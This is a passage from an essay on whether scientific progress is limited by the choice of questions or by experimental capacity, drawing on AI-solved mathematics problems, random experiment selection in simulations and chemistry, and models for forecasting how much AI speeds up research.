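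The ten answers were still useful. They are examples of what Swanson called undiscovered public knowledge. Mathematicians had published solutions to the problems, but the solutions had not reached the person who kept the catalogue.

New proofs came within about three months. Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems* cites a January 2026 count of 15 Erdős problems that had moved from open to solved since Christmas. AI was credited in 11 of the solutions. Mathematician Terence Tao listed eight problems on which AI had made real progress.

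Tao thought AI was doing well largely because few people had tried these problems. A few Erdős problems are famous and very hard, but there is a "long tail" of obscure ones, many with fairly simple solutions that nobody had looked for. A company can run a model on hundreds of them, which no mathematician has the time or much reason to do. Tao therefore cautioned against using the number of solved problems to judge how AI would do on the hard ones.

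These obscure problems resemble magnesium diboride in its bottle. There were hundreds, and nobody had a reason to pick any particular one.

AI then began to solve famous problems too. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, according to the company's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*. Many mathematicians had worked on this, so neglect does not explain why the problem stayed open for eighty years.

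OpenAI published ten more results around the start of August and said each had cost less than $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. OpenAI also said nobody had made progress on the main results for at least a decade. But mathematicians told Scientific American that two of the most exciting proofs used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. If the proofs needed those ideas, their discovery lag was short, even though the problems were old.

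### Epoch's test on 68 hard problems

Companies can choose which successes to announce, so Epoch AI ran a test that also counted the failures. It asked Bloom to pick the unsolved Erdős problems he thought were both significant and difficult, and he chose 68. Five models each got one attempt at every problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. They had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. They had no internet access but could search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

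GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, which brought its total to five.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
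| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. The successful attempts cost less than $5,400, so about 98% of the money went on attempts that failed. Epoch AI could have saved most of its budget if it had known which problems Astra could solve. So the choice of problem matters a great deal even where no experiment is needed.

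The test may understate what the models can do, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. The proof that settled the unit-distance conjecture was 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had added to Lean's library.

Astra's score is also a poor guide to the state of the art later that autumn. By 29 October, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI. Tao's explanation fits the January successes well, but it does not fit these, because Bloom had picked the problems for their difficulty.

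### Four thousand problems at once

After giving another unreleased model about 4,000 open problems, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 6 October, grouped into 372 families of related results. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium chatbot, according to a company figure cited by DeBardeleben. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports the company's statement that almost all came from one AI agent and one prompt. A month earlier, OpenAI had used as many as 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

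Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems posed. They very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result, which presumably excludes the failures.

The most surprising result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of ½. Previously, mathematicians knew only that these real parts lie between 0 and 1, excluding a thin, narrowing sliver at each edge. The model's 199-page paper proves that none is above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. Someone outside OpenAI has rechecked a Lean version of the proof. The number theorist Frank Calegari said nobody had imagined proving this without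 also proving the full hypothesis.

Most of the results have less support. Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026) reports that 300 of 719 manuscripts, or about 42%, have a Lean proof of the main result. OpenAI had released 722 but withdrew three within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company also revised 14 others. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* lists faults in their proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

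That is 17 faulty manuscripts out of 722, or 2.4%, but it includes only the faults found in the first few days. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. Without that list, nobody outside the company can tell which kinds of problem the model still cannot solve.

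### How much had waited only for attention

A model can do a lot of work in three hours. Leech and colleagues estimate it at 1 to 20 million tokens, very roughly as much text as 10 to 200 books. Some of the problems the model solved, such as those about the zeta function, had occupied good mathematicians for generations. OpenAI also chose the 4,000 problems, and they may not be typical. So we can't conclude that nearly one open problem in ten needed only an afternoon of someone's time.

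Some other problems seem to have remained open because nobody who knew the right technique had applied it to them. *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) reports that the mathematician Roman Sauer found a favourite trick of his in the model's solutions to two problems that he says "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. Sauer and his colleagues had published the papers that the model drew on, but they had not applied the trick to these two problems. Swanson's idea about fish oil came from the same sort of gap between literatures, but a mathematician can settle such an idea without recruiting patients.

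Finding the most recent result that each proof depends on would give a better estimate of the delay. If a proof uses nothing published after 1980, the problem had been within reach for 46 years, whereas a proof that needs a 2024 paper implies a lag of two years. Epoch AI's test can't determine the delay, even though its library of papers ended in 2022, because the models had also learned from later papers in training.

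In a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the statistician Nate Silver asked whether more human effort would have done as well as AI did in the August results. He noted that there aren't many working mathematicians and that most of them also have to teach. AI companies may therefore account for a fairly large share of all the money recently spent on proving theorems. Silver guessed that giving mathematicians the same money would not help much in the short term unless they spent it on computing.

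If he's right, the supply of skilled work limited progress on many of these problems, and neither instruments nor good questions would have helped. The earlier cases couldn't show this as clearly because each also required an experiment or observation.

### Who asked the questions

People had already posed the problems that AI is known to have solved. Erdős alone left hundreds of open problems, and OpenAI easily found 4,000. The results are therefore strong evidence that AI can answer questions, but little evidence about whether it can ask good ones.

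There may be exceptions in the October release. Several mathematicians told Scientific American they suspected the model had posed some of the questions itself, because those questions seemed too specific, or too contrary to what experts believed, for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of them. The suspicion is hard to test, because OpenAI has published prompts for only ten of the proofs and, Infobae reports, did not answer the magazine's question about this. Even if the mathematicians are right, it is too early to know whether the model's questions are fruitful, since that depends on whether their answers lead to further discoveries.

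A much simpler program did generate fruitful questions in the 1980s. Siemion Fajtlowicz, of the University of Houston, wrote Graffiti, which generated possible inequalities between properties of networks and discarded those that failed on its stored examples. He sent lists of the remaining conjectures to other mathematicians. Fan Chung proved one in 1988, and Erdős worked on some. So a computer can produce questions that experts find worth answering, at least where it can test many examples quickly. But Fajtlowicz chose which properties the program compared, and people decided which of its conjectures were interesting.

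A long proof also requires its author to pose smaller questions along the way. The zeta paper introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, and someone or something had to decide it was worth building. This is also a way of choosing questions, though it is easier to judge than the choice of a research topic because the final goal is fixed.

Mathematicians who choose their own questions have also started to use AI. The share of mathematics preprints that acknowledge using it rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, and 6% credit it with a substantial contribution to the research. Most authors who acknowledge using AI therefore probably use it as an assistant.

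The companies' work could even leave fewer shared questions, because mathematicians may keep promising directions to themselves. Tao warned in September, in a passage Willison quotes, that a mere rumour of someone working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on Navier–Stokes, have already accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which the company denies.

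### Records in a table of graphs

In the degree-diameter problem, a small area of mathematics, a computer can check an answer almost immediately. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. The problem asks how many points a graph can have if each point has at most a given number of lines (the degree) and can be reached from any other in at most a given number of steps (the diameter).

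Suppose each point can have at most three lines, and any two points must be at most two steps apart. Any point then has at most three neighbours, and each of those leads to at most two more points, so the graph can't have more than 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 points. Mathematicians know a graph with 10. For most larger limits, they don't know the largest possible graph, and they maintain a table of the largest one found for each of 126 combinations of limits.

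DeBardeleben counts 192 record replacements in the table from the start of 2026 to 7 October, affecting 80 of the 126 entries. Some entries changed several times, so larger graphs had already replaced 112 of the 192 new records by then. The burst coincides with the arrival of AI systems that automatically write, test and improve search programs.

DeBardeleben does not credit AI with all of these records. The log of earlier years is incomplete, so part of the apparent jump may come from better record-keeping. The timing alone can't show what caused each improvement, and a single new search method, with or without AI, can also improve many entries at once. The table is better evidence of how fast a field can move when searching and checking need only a computer than of how much AI contributed.

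### Checking and understanding the results

Proofs take much longer to check than graphs. After the withdrawals, 419 of OpenAI's manuscripts had no Lean proof of their main result. If two referees each spent a week on every one, which would be quick, the checking would take 838 weeks of work, or about 34,000 hours. The model's 372 results took about 1,100 hours of thinking, at three hours each and not counting its failures. On these assumptions, checking even part of the release by hand would take about 30 times as many hours as producing all of it.

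AI proofs are also hard to check because their mistakes differ from a person's. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt says that models may overstate a published result they cite, or bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid of First Proof, a group of mathematicians who test models on research questions, says the group learned how difficult such answers are to check. He adds that it is tempting to say no human who understood the words would make some of the mistakes. A referee who looks where people usually go wrong may therefore miss these mistakes.

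An undetected error can also spread to results that depend on it. The release includes a claimed answer to a famous question about whether any algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release, and neither had been independently confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote about it.

More Lean proofs would remove much of this difficulty, and AI can write them. But someone still has to check that the Lean statement matches the claim. For Navier–Stokes, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof differs from the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

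On 26 October OpenAI claimed a much larger result in theoretical physics, that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics, rests on sound mathematics. Five physicists kept the 1,147-page proof private while they examined it. When they released it, the blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock* objected that their assessments mostly confirm that the Lean code matches the written claims. The post argues that some of those claims have little to do with the physics OpenAI says they describe, a mismatch no proof checker can detect.

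A correct proof may also teach its readers very little. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, had a better experience with the papers he looked at and thought they cited other people's work better than before. Mathematicians told The Verge that understanding the whole release would take years.

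Whether this slows further discovery depends partly on whether people or models make the next one. Leech and colleagues note that four other papers in the release already cite the zeta result, and that an outside follow-up appeared within days. A model can use a true theorem that no person has properly understood, but mathematicians who want to know why it is true or what to ask next still have to read the 199 pages.

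## What the cases share and where they differ

Mathematics is the only one of the six cases in which nobody had to wait for an experiment or an observation. In the other five, poor choices and scarce tests both played some part. For each case, one can ask whether twice as many experiments of the usual kind would have brought the discovery forward, and whether the same number aimed at a different question would have. These are rough answers:

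| Case | What was missing | Would twice as many of the usual experiments have helped? | Would a different question have helped? | Years lost to each limit | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnesium diboride | A reason to test it | Hardly | Yes, with perhaps a day's work | Selection 40 to 50, capacity almost none | High |
| Hot Jupiters | A search of many stars for short orbits | A little | Yes, though success was not certain | About 15 in all: selection 0 to 6, capacity the rest | Medium |
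| Little-studied genes | Laboratories willing to take them on, and reagents | Hardly | Yes, after some preparation | Selection over 20 so far, capacity perhaps a year or two per gene | Medium |
| New drugs | Laboratory tests that predict what happens in patients | More screening would not, but faster trials would | Yes, for the choice of protein | Selection up to 10, capacity 13 or 14 | Medium for trials, low for the rest |
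| Fish oil and magnesium | Someone to combine two sets of papers, then large trials | Yes | A little | Selection a few, capacity most of a decade | Low |
| Open problems in mathematics | Skilled people with time | Not applicable | No, the questions were already in print | Neither limit, but perhaps decades of missing work | Low |

The figures for hot Jupiters are estimates of how quickly Campbell and Walker could have found one if they had been looking. They could have covered about 96 stars in 12 years, or eight a year. If 1% of stars have a hot Jupiter, a search needs 69 stars for an even chance of including one, which would have taken until about 1989, six years before the real discovery. If only 0.5% have one, it needs 138 stars and 17 years, so asking the right question would not have been enough to bring the discovery forward. That is probably too pessimistic, because a search for short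 orbits might also have been given more telescope time.

For drugs, the average wait between a protein's discovery and its first trial is 16 years. Subtracting the five or six years that laboratory work usually takes gives the upper limit of ten years for selection. Researchers spent part of those ten years learning what the protein does, but nobody has measured how much.

Magnesium diboride is the only case in which a different question would have been nearly enough by itself. An astronomer or a geneticist who asked the right question would still have had years of work to do. But doubling the usual experiments would also have achieved little for magnesium diboride, genes or drug screening, because most of the extra experiments would have studied the same things as the earlier ones.

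Mathematics fits the test badly because mathematicians had the questions but not enough hours to work on them. Those hours of skilled thought are cognitive work, which is neither question selection nor experimental capacity.

### Why feasible questions go untried

Physicists overlooked magnesium diboride because their rule of thumb was to look among compounds of transition metals, and magnesium is not a transition metal. Astronomers had a theory of how planets form, which predicted no giant planets close to their stars. A theory is harder to ignore than a rule of thumb because it gives a reason for not looking, but its assumptions can also be checked. This theory assumed that planets stay roughly where they form, and by 1980 Goldreich and Tremaine had already worked out how planets might move.

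Geneticists know that thousands of genes have yet to be studied, but working on them is bad for a career. Isserlin, Bader and colleagues (2011) explain why in *The human genome and drug discovery after a decade*. Grant applicants have to explain their project in terms of existing knowledge and show preliminary results, which is difficult for a protein that nobody has studied. Reviewers tend to call such proposals fishing expeditions. Journals also prefer results that fit what is already known, so a paper on a new protein needs more work to reach a good journal.

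The effect was very persistent for kinases, a family of 518 human proteins that includes many drug targets. The 50 most popular kinases received 84% of the family's citations up to 2002, when researchers published a map of the whole family. They still received 77% between 2003 and 2008, and 74% in 2009. The 300 least popular shared 5% in 2009. Three obscure kinases became popular in those years, and researchers had found genetic links between all three and human disease.

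The link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome went unnoticed because the relevant facts were in separate literatures, and many of the obscure Erdős problems stayed open because nobody had the time. Drug screening differs from these cases because companies were asking a reasonable question, whether a compound would help patients, but using a test that couldn't answer it.

More cognitive work would help most with the shortage of time, at least where answers can be checked quickly. It should also help connect separate literatures, but perhaps less than expected. Rodriguez-Esteban found that the share of possible pairs of facts that led to a new link barely changed over several decades, though the number of pairs grew enormously. Searching the literature became far easier in that time, so the share should have risen more if finding papers had been the main obstacle.

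Rules of thumb and theories are harder to judge. A system that searched the literature in 1980 could have found both Struve's proposal and the theory of migrating planets, and shown them to the committee that allocated telescope time. But a system that learns from past successes may also learn the rule of thumb. Models trained on data without copper oxides did this, and they failed on copper oxides.

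Cognitive work would probably do least to ease career pressures. In the earlier example, a young researcher who needed two papers had a 35% chance of getting them from three risky projects. If she could finish six projects in the same time, her chance would rise to 77%. But in a laboratory science, she can finish six only if the experiments also go faster. A funder or employer that counts a well-executed failure in her favour would help her more directly.

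### How the limits affect each other

Past choices of question can limit the experiments researchers can run today, as with the shortage of reagents for neglected genes. The best evidence that tools in turn steer research comes from the 48 human nuclear receptors, proteins that switch genes on or off when a hormone or similar molecule binds to them. Researchers discovered about 30 of these receptors at around the same time in the 1990s, without knowing what most of them did. Drug companies thought any of them might be a good target, so they tried to make a chemical probe, a molecule that turns the receptor on or off, for each one. They succeeded for some but not others.

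Isserlin and colleagues found that by 2009 each of the 19 most-cited receptors had a high-quality probe that anyone could buy, while only two of the other 29 had one. A genetic link to disease often attracted the first papers on a receptor, but over time the number of papers was more closely tied to whether such a probe was available. Probes that worked poorly in cells, or that companies kept to themselves, did not have the same effect.

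This comes closer to showing cause and effect than most such comparisons, because the companies tried to make probes for the whole family, not only its popular members. But it is still a correlation. Receptors that bind small molecules easily are easier to make probes for and may also be more important in the body, and suppliers are more likely to sell probes that people are asking for.

The pattern is also hard to break. Aled Edwards, who worked on the receptor study, told The Scientist that a tool for an unstudied protein has no commercial value and is very hard to justify to funders. They usually want to know why the protein matters, which nobody can tell them without the tool. Edwards thinks the money has to come from a dedicated fund, but admits that many scientists would rather spend it on excellent projects that already go unfunded.

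The cost of a test also determines how much it is worth spending on deciding what to test. Suppose a day of laboratory work costs $1,000 and a day of a physicist's time costs about the same. If she spends a week deciding whether a compound deserves a one-day test, the decision costs five times as much as the test, so she would do better to cool the powder and test it. A phase 2 clinical trial costs about $59 million. If a company spends $2 million reviewing the evidence beforehand, the review pays for itself if it has more than about one chance in thirty (2/59 ≈ 0.034) of stopping a trial that would have failed. This calculation leaves aside the risk that the review stops a good trial.

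People get better at choosing what to test by seeing the results of earlier tests, but expensive tests produce few results. The robots in the Ginkgo project gave the model plenty to learn from, while a drug company may see only a handful of phase 2 results in a year. Good judgement is therefore likely to be scarcest where it would save the most money. Better laboratory tests of the kind Scannell recommends would weed out bad compounds and give people more results to learn from.

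### Whether to choose experiments at random

If rules, theories and careers all lead them to the same areas of research, perhaps scientists should choose experiments with less guidance. Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman (2021) tested this idea with a simulation in *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*. A revised version of the paper appeared in *Collective Intelligence* in February 2026.

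The simulated scientists, or agents, explore an artificial world in which every observation has 20 or 100 measurable properties, like the height, weight and brain size of an alien species. The observations fall into 2, 10 or 30 clusters, and some properties are related to each other. To run an experiment, an agent fixes the value of one property and records some or all of the others. Its theory is a small neural network that compresses each observation into three or six numbers and uses them to estimate the original. The agents also share data or theories with each other.

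The agents followed different strategies for choosing experiments:

- Confirming agents looked near an earlier observation that their theory explained well.
- Falsifying agents looked near one that it explained badly.
- Others looked where their theory and a colleague's disagreed, or combined this with one of the first two strategies.
- Novelty-seeking agents looked as far as possible from what they had already seen.
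- The remaining agents chose at random.

Every agent except the purely random ones began with ten random observations and made a tenth of its later choices at random. The main comparison covered 9,060 runs. The random agents' theories best described the world as a whole, and the novelty-seekers' theories usually came second. Confirming agents did worst, adding almost twice as much error relative to random choice as falsifying agents did.

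When Dubova and colleagues instead scored each theory only on the data its own group had collected, the order nearly reversed. The confirming agents had gathered a narrow set of observations that were easy to explain, so they seemed to do very well. Giving the agents up to 100 random observations each before they followed their strategies did not change the ranking.

The result depends on what counts as success. The agents had to describe the whole world accurately, which suits an agent that has sampled widely. Physicists looking for a better superconductor wanted one exceptional compound. A theory that was right about 4,999 compounds and wrong only about magnesium diboride would have scored almost perfectly in a simulation like this. The falsifying agents were also cautious and kept testing near an earlier failure. A scientist who wants to refute a theory might instead test its most surprising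 prediction about something nobody has looked at. Every experiment in the simulation took the same effort, but a real one may be easier when scientists can already use a theory to choose the apparatus.

In *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?*, Jessica Hullman (2022) raises a more basic objection. Drawing an experiment at random requires a list of possible experiments, and that list already contains a good deal of theory. In her own field, the study of how people read charts, a researcher would have to list the kinds of chart, the tasks and the data sets before drawing from them, and would leave out whatever she had not thought of. Similarly, a random draw from all known compounds of two elements could have turned up the superconductor magnesium diboride but never a copper oxide, which needs at least three elements to become a high-temperature superconductor.

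Dubova replied in the comments that perfectly neutral experiments are probably impossible, but so are perfect attempts at falsification, and scientists can still be more or less guided by theory. That seems fair. Another commenter gave an example of how random choice can help even when the list is incomplete. Economists once disagreed about whether a standard theory, Nash equilibrium, predicts how people behave in simple games. Supporters kept testing it on games where it works, while critics picked games where it fails. Some researchers then proposed testing it on randomly selected games.

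Musslick, Hewson and colleagues (2023), in *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research*, repeated the comparison with more realistic material. Dubova was on the team, so the check is not fully independent. The team generated artificial data from four established models of human thinking, including one of how people choose between gambles. A program then ran 50 rounds of ten experiments and fitted a simple statistical model to the results. Choosing experiments at random beat the guided strategies in most comparisons. But for the gambles, trying to falsify the current model worked significantly better than random choice.

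By contrast, guided choice clearly beat random choice in the simulations of *Experiment Selection in Meta-Analytic Piecemeal Causal Discovery*. The difference may lie in what guided the choice. The program in those simulations tracks all the causal relations that remain possible after each experiment and looks for a next experiment that would narrow them down, while Dubova's agents each follow a single theory that may be wrong from the start. Guidance works well if the right answer is among the possibilities someone has written down, but for the superconductors and the planets, it was not among those most people were using.

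Dubova herself thinks it is too early for scientists to give up carefully designed experiments, according to Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026).

### Random reactions in the laboratory

In *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019) tested random choice in experiments with real chemicals. They studied crystals that form when chemists heat metal compounds in water with an amine, a type of nitrogen-containing molecule. Of the 415 amines in the published record, 70 appeared in 79% of the crystals, although one would expect chemists to try many different amines because changing the amine changes the crystal's structure.

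Chemists had apparently kept using the popular amines because other chemists did. To test whether these amines worked better, the team picked 27 of them and 28 that chemists had rarely or never used, all sold at similar prices. It planned ten reactions for each amine, with the acidity and the amount of amine drawn at random, and carried out 548. At least one good crystal formed with 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and 21 of the 28 others (75%). The difference could easily be chance, but there was no sign that the popular amines were better.

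The team then trained one set of machine-learning models on 467 reactions that people had chosen and another on 370 of the random reactions, which covered the same amines. It tested the best model from each set on 110 new reactions with amines absent from both training sets.

| | Trained on human choices | Trained on random choices |
|---|---|---|
| Training reactions | 467 | 370 |
| Predictions that were correct | 69% | 79% |
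| Successful reactions that it predicted | 46% | 85% |

Only 41 of the 110 test reactions succeeded, so a model that always predicted failure would have been right 63% of the time. By that standard, the model trained on human choices had learned rather little. The two models' predictions differed for 23 reactions. The model trained on human choices predicted failure for all 23, but 16 succeeded.

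The comparison somewhat favours the random data, because the team also drew the test reactions at random, and a model usually does best on cases that resemble its training data. In a follow-up, the team ran reactions that only one of the models predicted would work. For two amines, each model made such predictions, and the one trained on human choices did slightly better, with 16 successes in 20 against 12 in 20. For six other amines, only the model trained on random choices made any, and at least one reaction worked for each amine. The chemists' experience was a good guide to conditions that work, but their choices left out many others that also work.

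The random reactions also drew on theory. Jia and colleagues set limits based on what was chemically possible and made values close to those in the literature the most likely. They kept the other ingredients, the temperature and the heating time fixed. The method may have worked so well because the team used what chemists knew to rule out hopeless reactions and left the rest to chance.

A field with cheap tests could do the same with a small share of its experiments. In the invented figures from the magnesium diboride case, ten laboratories each test 250 compounds a year, and there is one record breaker among 5,000 untested compounds. If each laboratory gave a tenth of its tests to compounds drawn at random from a shared list, together they would test 250 of these a year, finish the list in 20 years and have an even chance of finding the record breaker within ten. Had they started in 1960,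 they would have reached that even chance around 1970, while the actual discovery came in 2001. Each laboratory would still have used nine tenths of its tests on compounds it thought promising. If the laboratories did not share a list and sometimes repeated each other's tests, they would need about 14 years to reach an even chance.

The same policy would be absurd for clinical trials. Each trial costs $59 million, so nobody can afford to test drugs without a particular reason to think they will work, and it would be wrong to give such drugs to patients.

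### Which delays anyone notices

Like Potter's survey of inventions, these cases leave out discoveries that existing tools make possible but no one has made yet, and some of those may have been possible the longest. This omission makes poor choice of questions look less common than it is.

The choice of famous examples has the opposite effect, because a powder that sat in a bottle for fifty years makes a better story than a drug delayed two years by slow trial recruitment. Long delays were the exception in Potter's survey, which did not pick inventions for being late.

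This problem affects the gene, drug and mathematics cases less because their evidence starts from a long list, such as all human genes or a catalogue of open problems, rather than from one late discovery. None of them is as clear a failure of question selection as magnesium diboride. Genes come closest, but studying them often requires new reagents first. Delays caused almost entirely by a bad choice of question are therefore probably rarer than the famous stories suggest.

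Delays caused by a poor choice of questions could be uncommon and still account for much of the time lost. Suppose that, of 100 discoveries, 90 each wait five years for laboratory capacity and ten each wait fifty years for someone to ask the question. A historian who collects only delays of more than thirty years will find that a poor choice of questions caused all of them, although it caused only a tenth of the delays overall. But those ten delays make up 500 of the 950 years lost.

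## What this implies for forecasts of AI and science

In the example of 100 delayed discoveries, an AI that picked the right questions but left laboratories as they are could save up to 500 of the 950 lost years, while an AI that only read and wrote faster might save almost none.

Forecasters usually model AI's effect on research in one of two ways. Some add up the time each step of a project takes. Others treat thinking and experiments as inputs that can partly replace each other.

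### Adding up the steps

Suppose that 45% of a project's time is cognitive work, 45% is physical work, and 10% is waiting that nobody can shorten, such as the time a tumour takes to grow in a mouse. If AI makes the cognitive work 100 times faster and robots make the physical work 25 times faster, the project takes

0.45/100 + 0.45/25 + 0.10 = 0.1225

of its original time, so it goes about 8 times faster. Over 80% of the remaining time is waiting. Making the cognitive work 1,000 times faster instead of 100 would raise the overall figure only from 8.2 to 8.4. Without the robots, the project would go only 1.8 times faster.

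The shares in this example are illustrative, but the speeds come from Hebenstreit and colleagues, who collected 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications on biomedical research and related work. Most were either below 3 or far higher. They therefore assume that current AI speeds up work by a factor of 2, and that a future AI needing almost no supervision would speed up cognitive work by a factor of 100 and physical work by a factor of 25. They apply these factors to an imaginary 36-month project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of laboratory work, three of which cannot be shortened. The table gives the project's length in months.

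| | Laboratory work as now | 2 times faster | 25 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work as now | 36.0 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| 2 times faster | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| 100 times faster | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

The largest speedups come from favourable cases. One AI system wrote Wikipedia-style articles in 8 minutes, while human editors reported needing 10 to 40 hours. An automated chemistry laboratory ran 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times as fast as a person who needs half a day for each. But it handled 16 samples at once, and running samples in parallel helps much less if a chemist needs the result of one reaction before choosing the next. Another robotic system made 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120, only 1.7 times as fast.

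Hebenstreit and colleagues also count publication and ethics approval as cognitive work, although much of that time is spent waiting for people. They cite figures of about six hours for a referee to review a paper and 17 weeks for peer review. A machine that reviewed papers instantly would save the six hours, but most of the 17 weeks would remain unless journals changed how they work. If six of the 24 cognitive months in their example are spent waiting like this, the best-case speedup falls from 10 times to a little under 4.

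They asked eight senior biomedical researchers whether the highest speed-up factors were plausible for projects they had led. Seven thought the factors were too high for generating hypotheses and for carrying out experiments, and all seven who answered about designing experiments said the same of that task. Four of the eight found a hundredfold speed-up plausible for preparing manuscripts. All eight expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools to be at least a moderate limit. The sample is small, and scientists may underestimate how much machines can take over the parts of their job they value most.

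Adding up the steps also ignores the quality of the ideas, because it assumes that a project needs the same number of experiments however well researchers choose them. If better choices cut the rounds of experiments in the 45–45–10 example to a third, the project would go 5.3 times faster instead of 1.8, even with no robots. This works only if the rounds run one after another, because dropping rounds that would have run at the same time saves money but no time.

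### When thinking can replace experiments

Economists often combine two inputs with a function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

*R* = (*a* × *C*^*r* + (1 − *a*) × *E*^*r*)^(1/*r*)

Here *R* is research output per year, *C* is cognitive work, *E* is the amount of experimentation, and *a* is the weight on cognitive work. *R*, *C* and *E* all start at 1. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − *r*). When it is 1, the formula becomes *C*^*a* × *E*^(1 − *a*).

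Scientists can replace an experiment with thought by calculating its result, or by designing one experiment that replaces three. The elasticity measures how easily they can keep doing this. The table assumes that AI multiplies cognitive work by 100 and that *a* is 0.5. The last column also assumes that better question selection triples the yield per experiment, so *E* is multiplied by 3.

| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the cognitive work | Output if yield per experiment also triples |
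|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 17 |
| 2 | 30 | 34 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, extra thinking can at most double output, but tripling the yield of experiments by choosing better questions nearly triples output on top of that. At an elasticity of 2, the same improvement in yield adds only about 14%. Better question selection is therefore worth most in the fields where experiments limit researchers most.

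The weight *a* = 0.5 is also illustrative, and nobody has measured it for science as a whole. At an elasticity of 0.5, the hundredfold increase in cognitive work multiplies output by 1.4 if *a* is 0.3 and by 3.3 if *a* is 0.7.

Forecasters can easily count the same benefit twice in this model. Choosing experiments well is cognitive work, so an elasticity estimated from scientists who already run fewer experiments because they choose carefully includes part of that benefit. A forecaster who assumes a high elasticity and also triples the yield is probably too optimistic.

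### How much better choices could save

DeBardeleben asks what would limit science if AI became better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly everything a scientist does on a computer. He expects a "scarcity inversion", in which ideas and analyses become plentiful, while science runs short of good selection, access to the physical world, well-supported conclusions, and institutions that can take responsibility for decisions. He does not estimate an overall speed-up.

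DeBardeleben imagines a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations reduce them to 40. The programme chooses six to make, but the instrument's schedule has room for only two. The example is realistic, although DeBardeleben works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which has rare facilities of its own and so some interest in the conclusion that facilities will matter more.

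Someone would still have to make measurements, as DeBardeleben insists, but an AI that was also better at choosing what to measure might need far fewer. If the simulations ranked the best composition first, the programme would not need to measure the other 9,999.

Choosing tests better can multiply the number of successes per test by at most one divided by the current success rate. Perfect choices could only double it if half of all tests already succeed, but could multiply it by 100 if one in a hundred does.

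| Tests described earlier | Share that succeeded | Most that perfect choices could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist's drugs on leukaemia cells | 4 of 8 | 2 times |
| Crystal-growing reactions drawn at random | 41 of 110 | 2.7 times |
| Drugs entering phase 1 trials | 12% | 8.3 times |
| Hosono's search for superconductors | about 3% | 33 times |

Nobody could reach these limits, because perfect choice means knowing every result in advance. They also count every success equally, which leaves out the benefit of finding a superb material instead of an ordinary one. But they show that, by this measure, tripling the yield is impossible for the leukaemia tests and conceivable for clinical trials.

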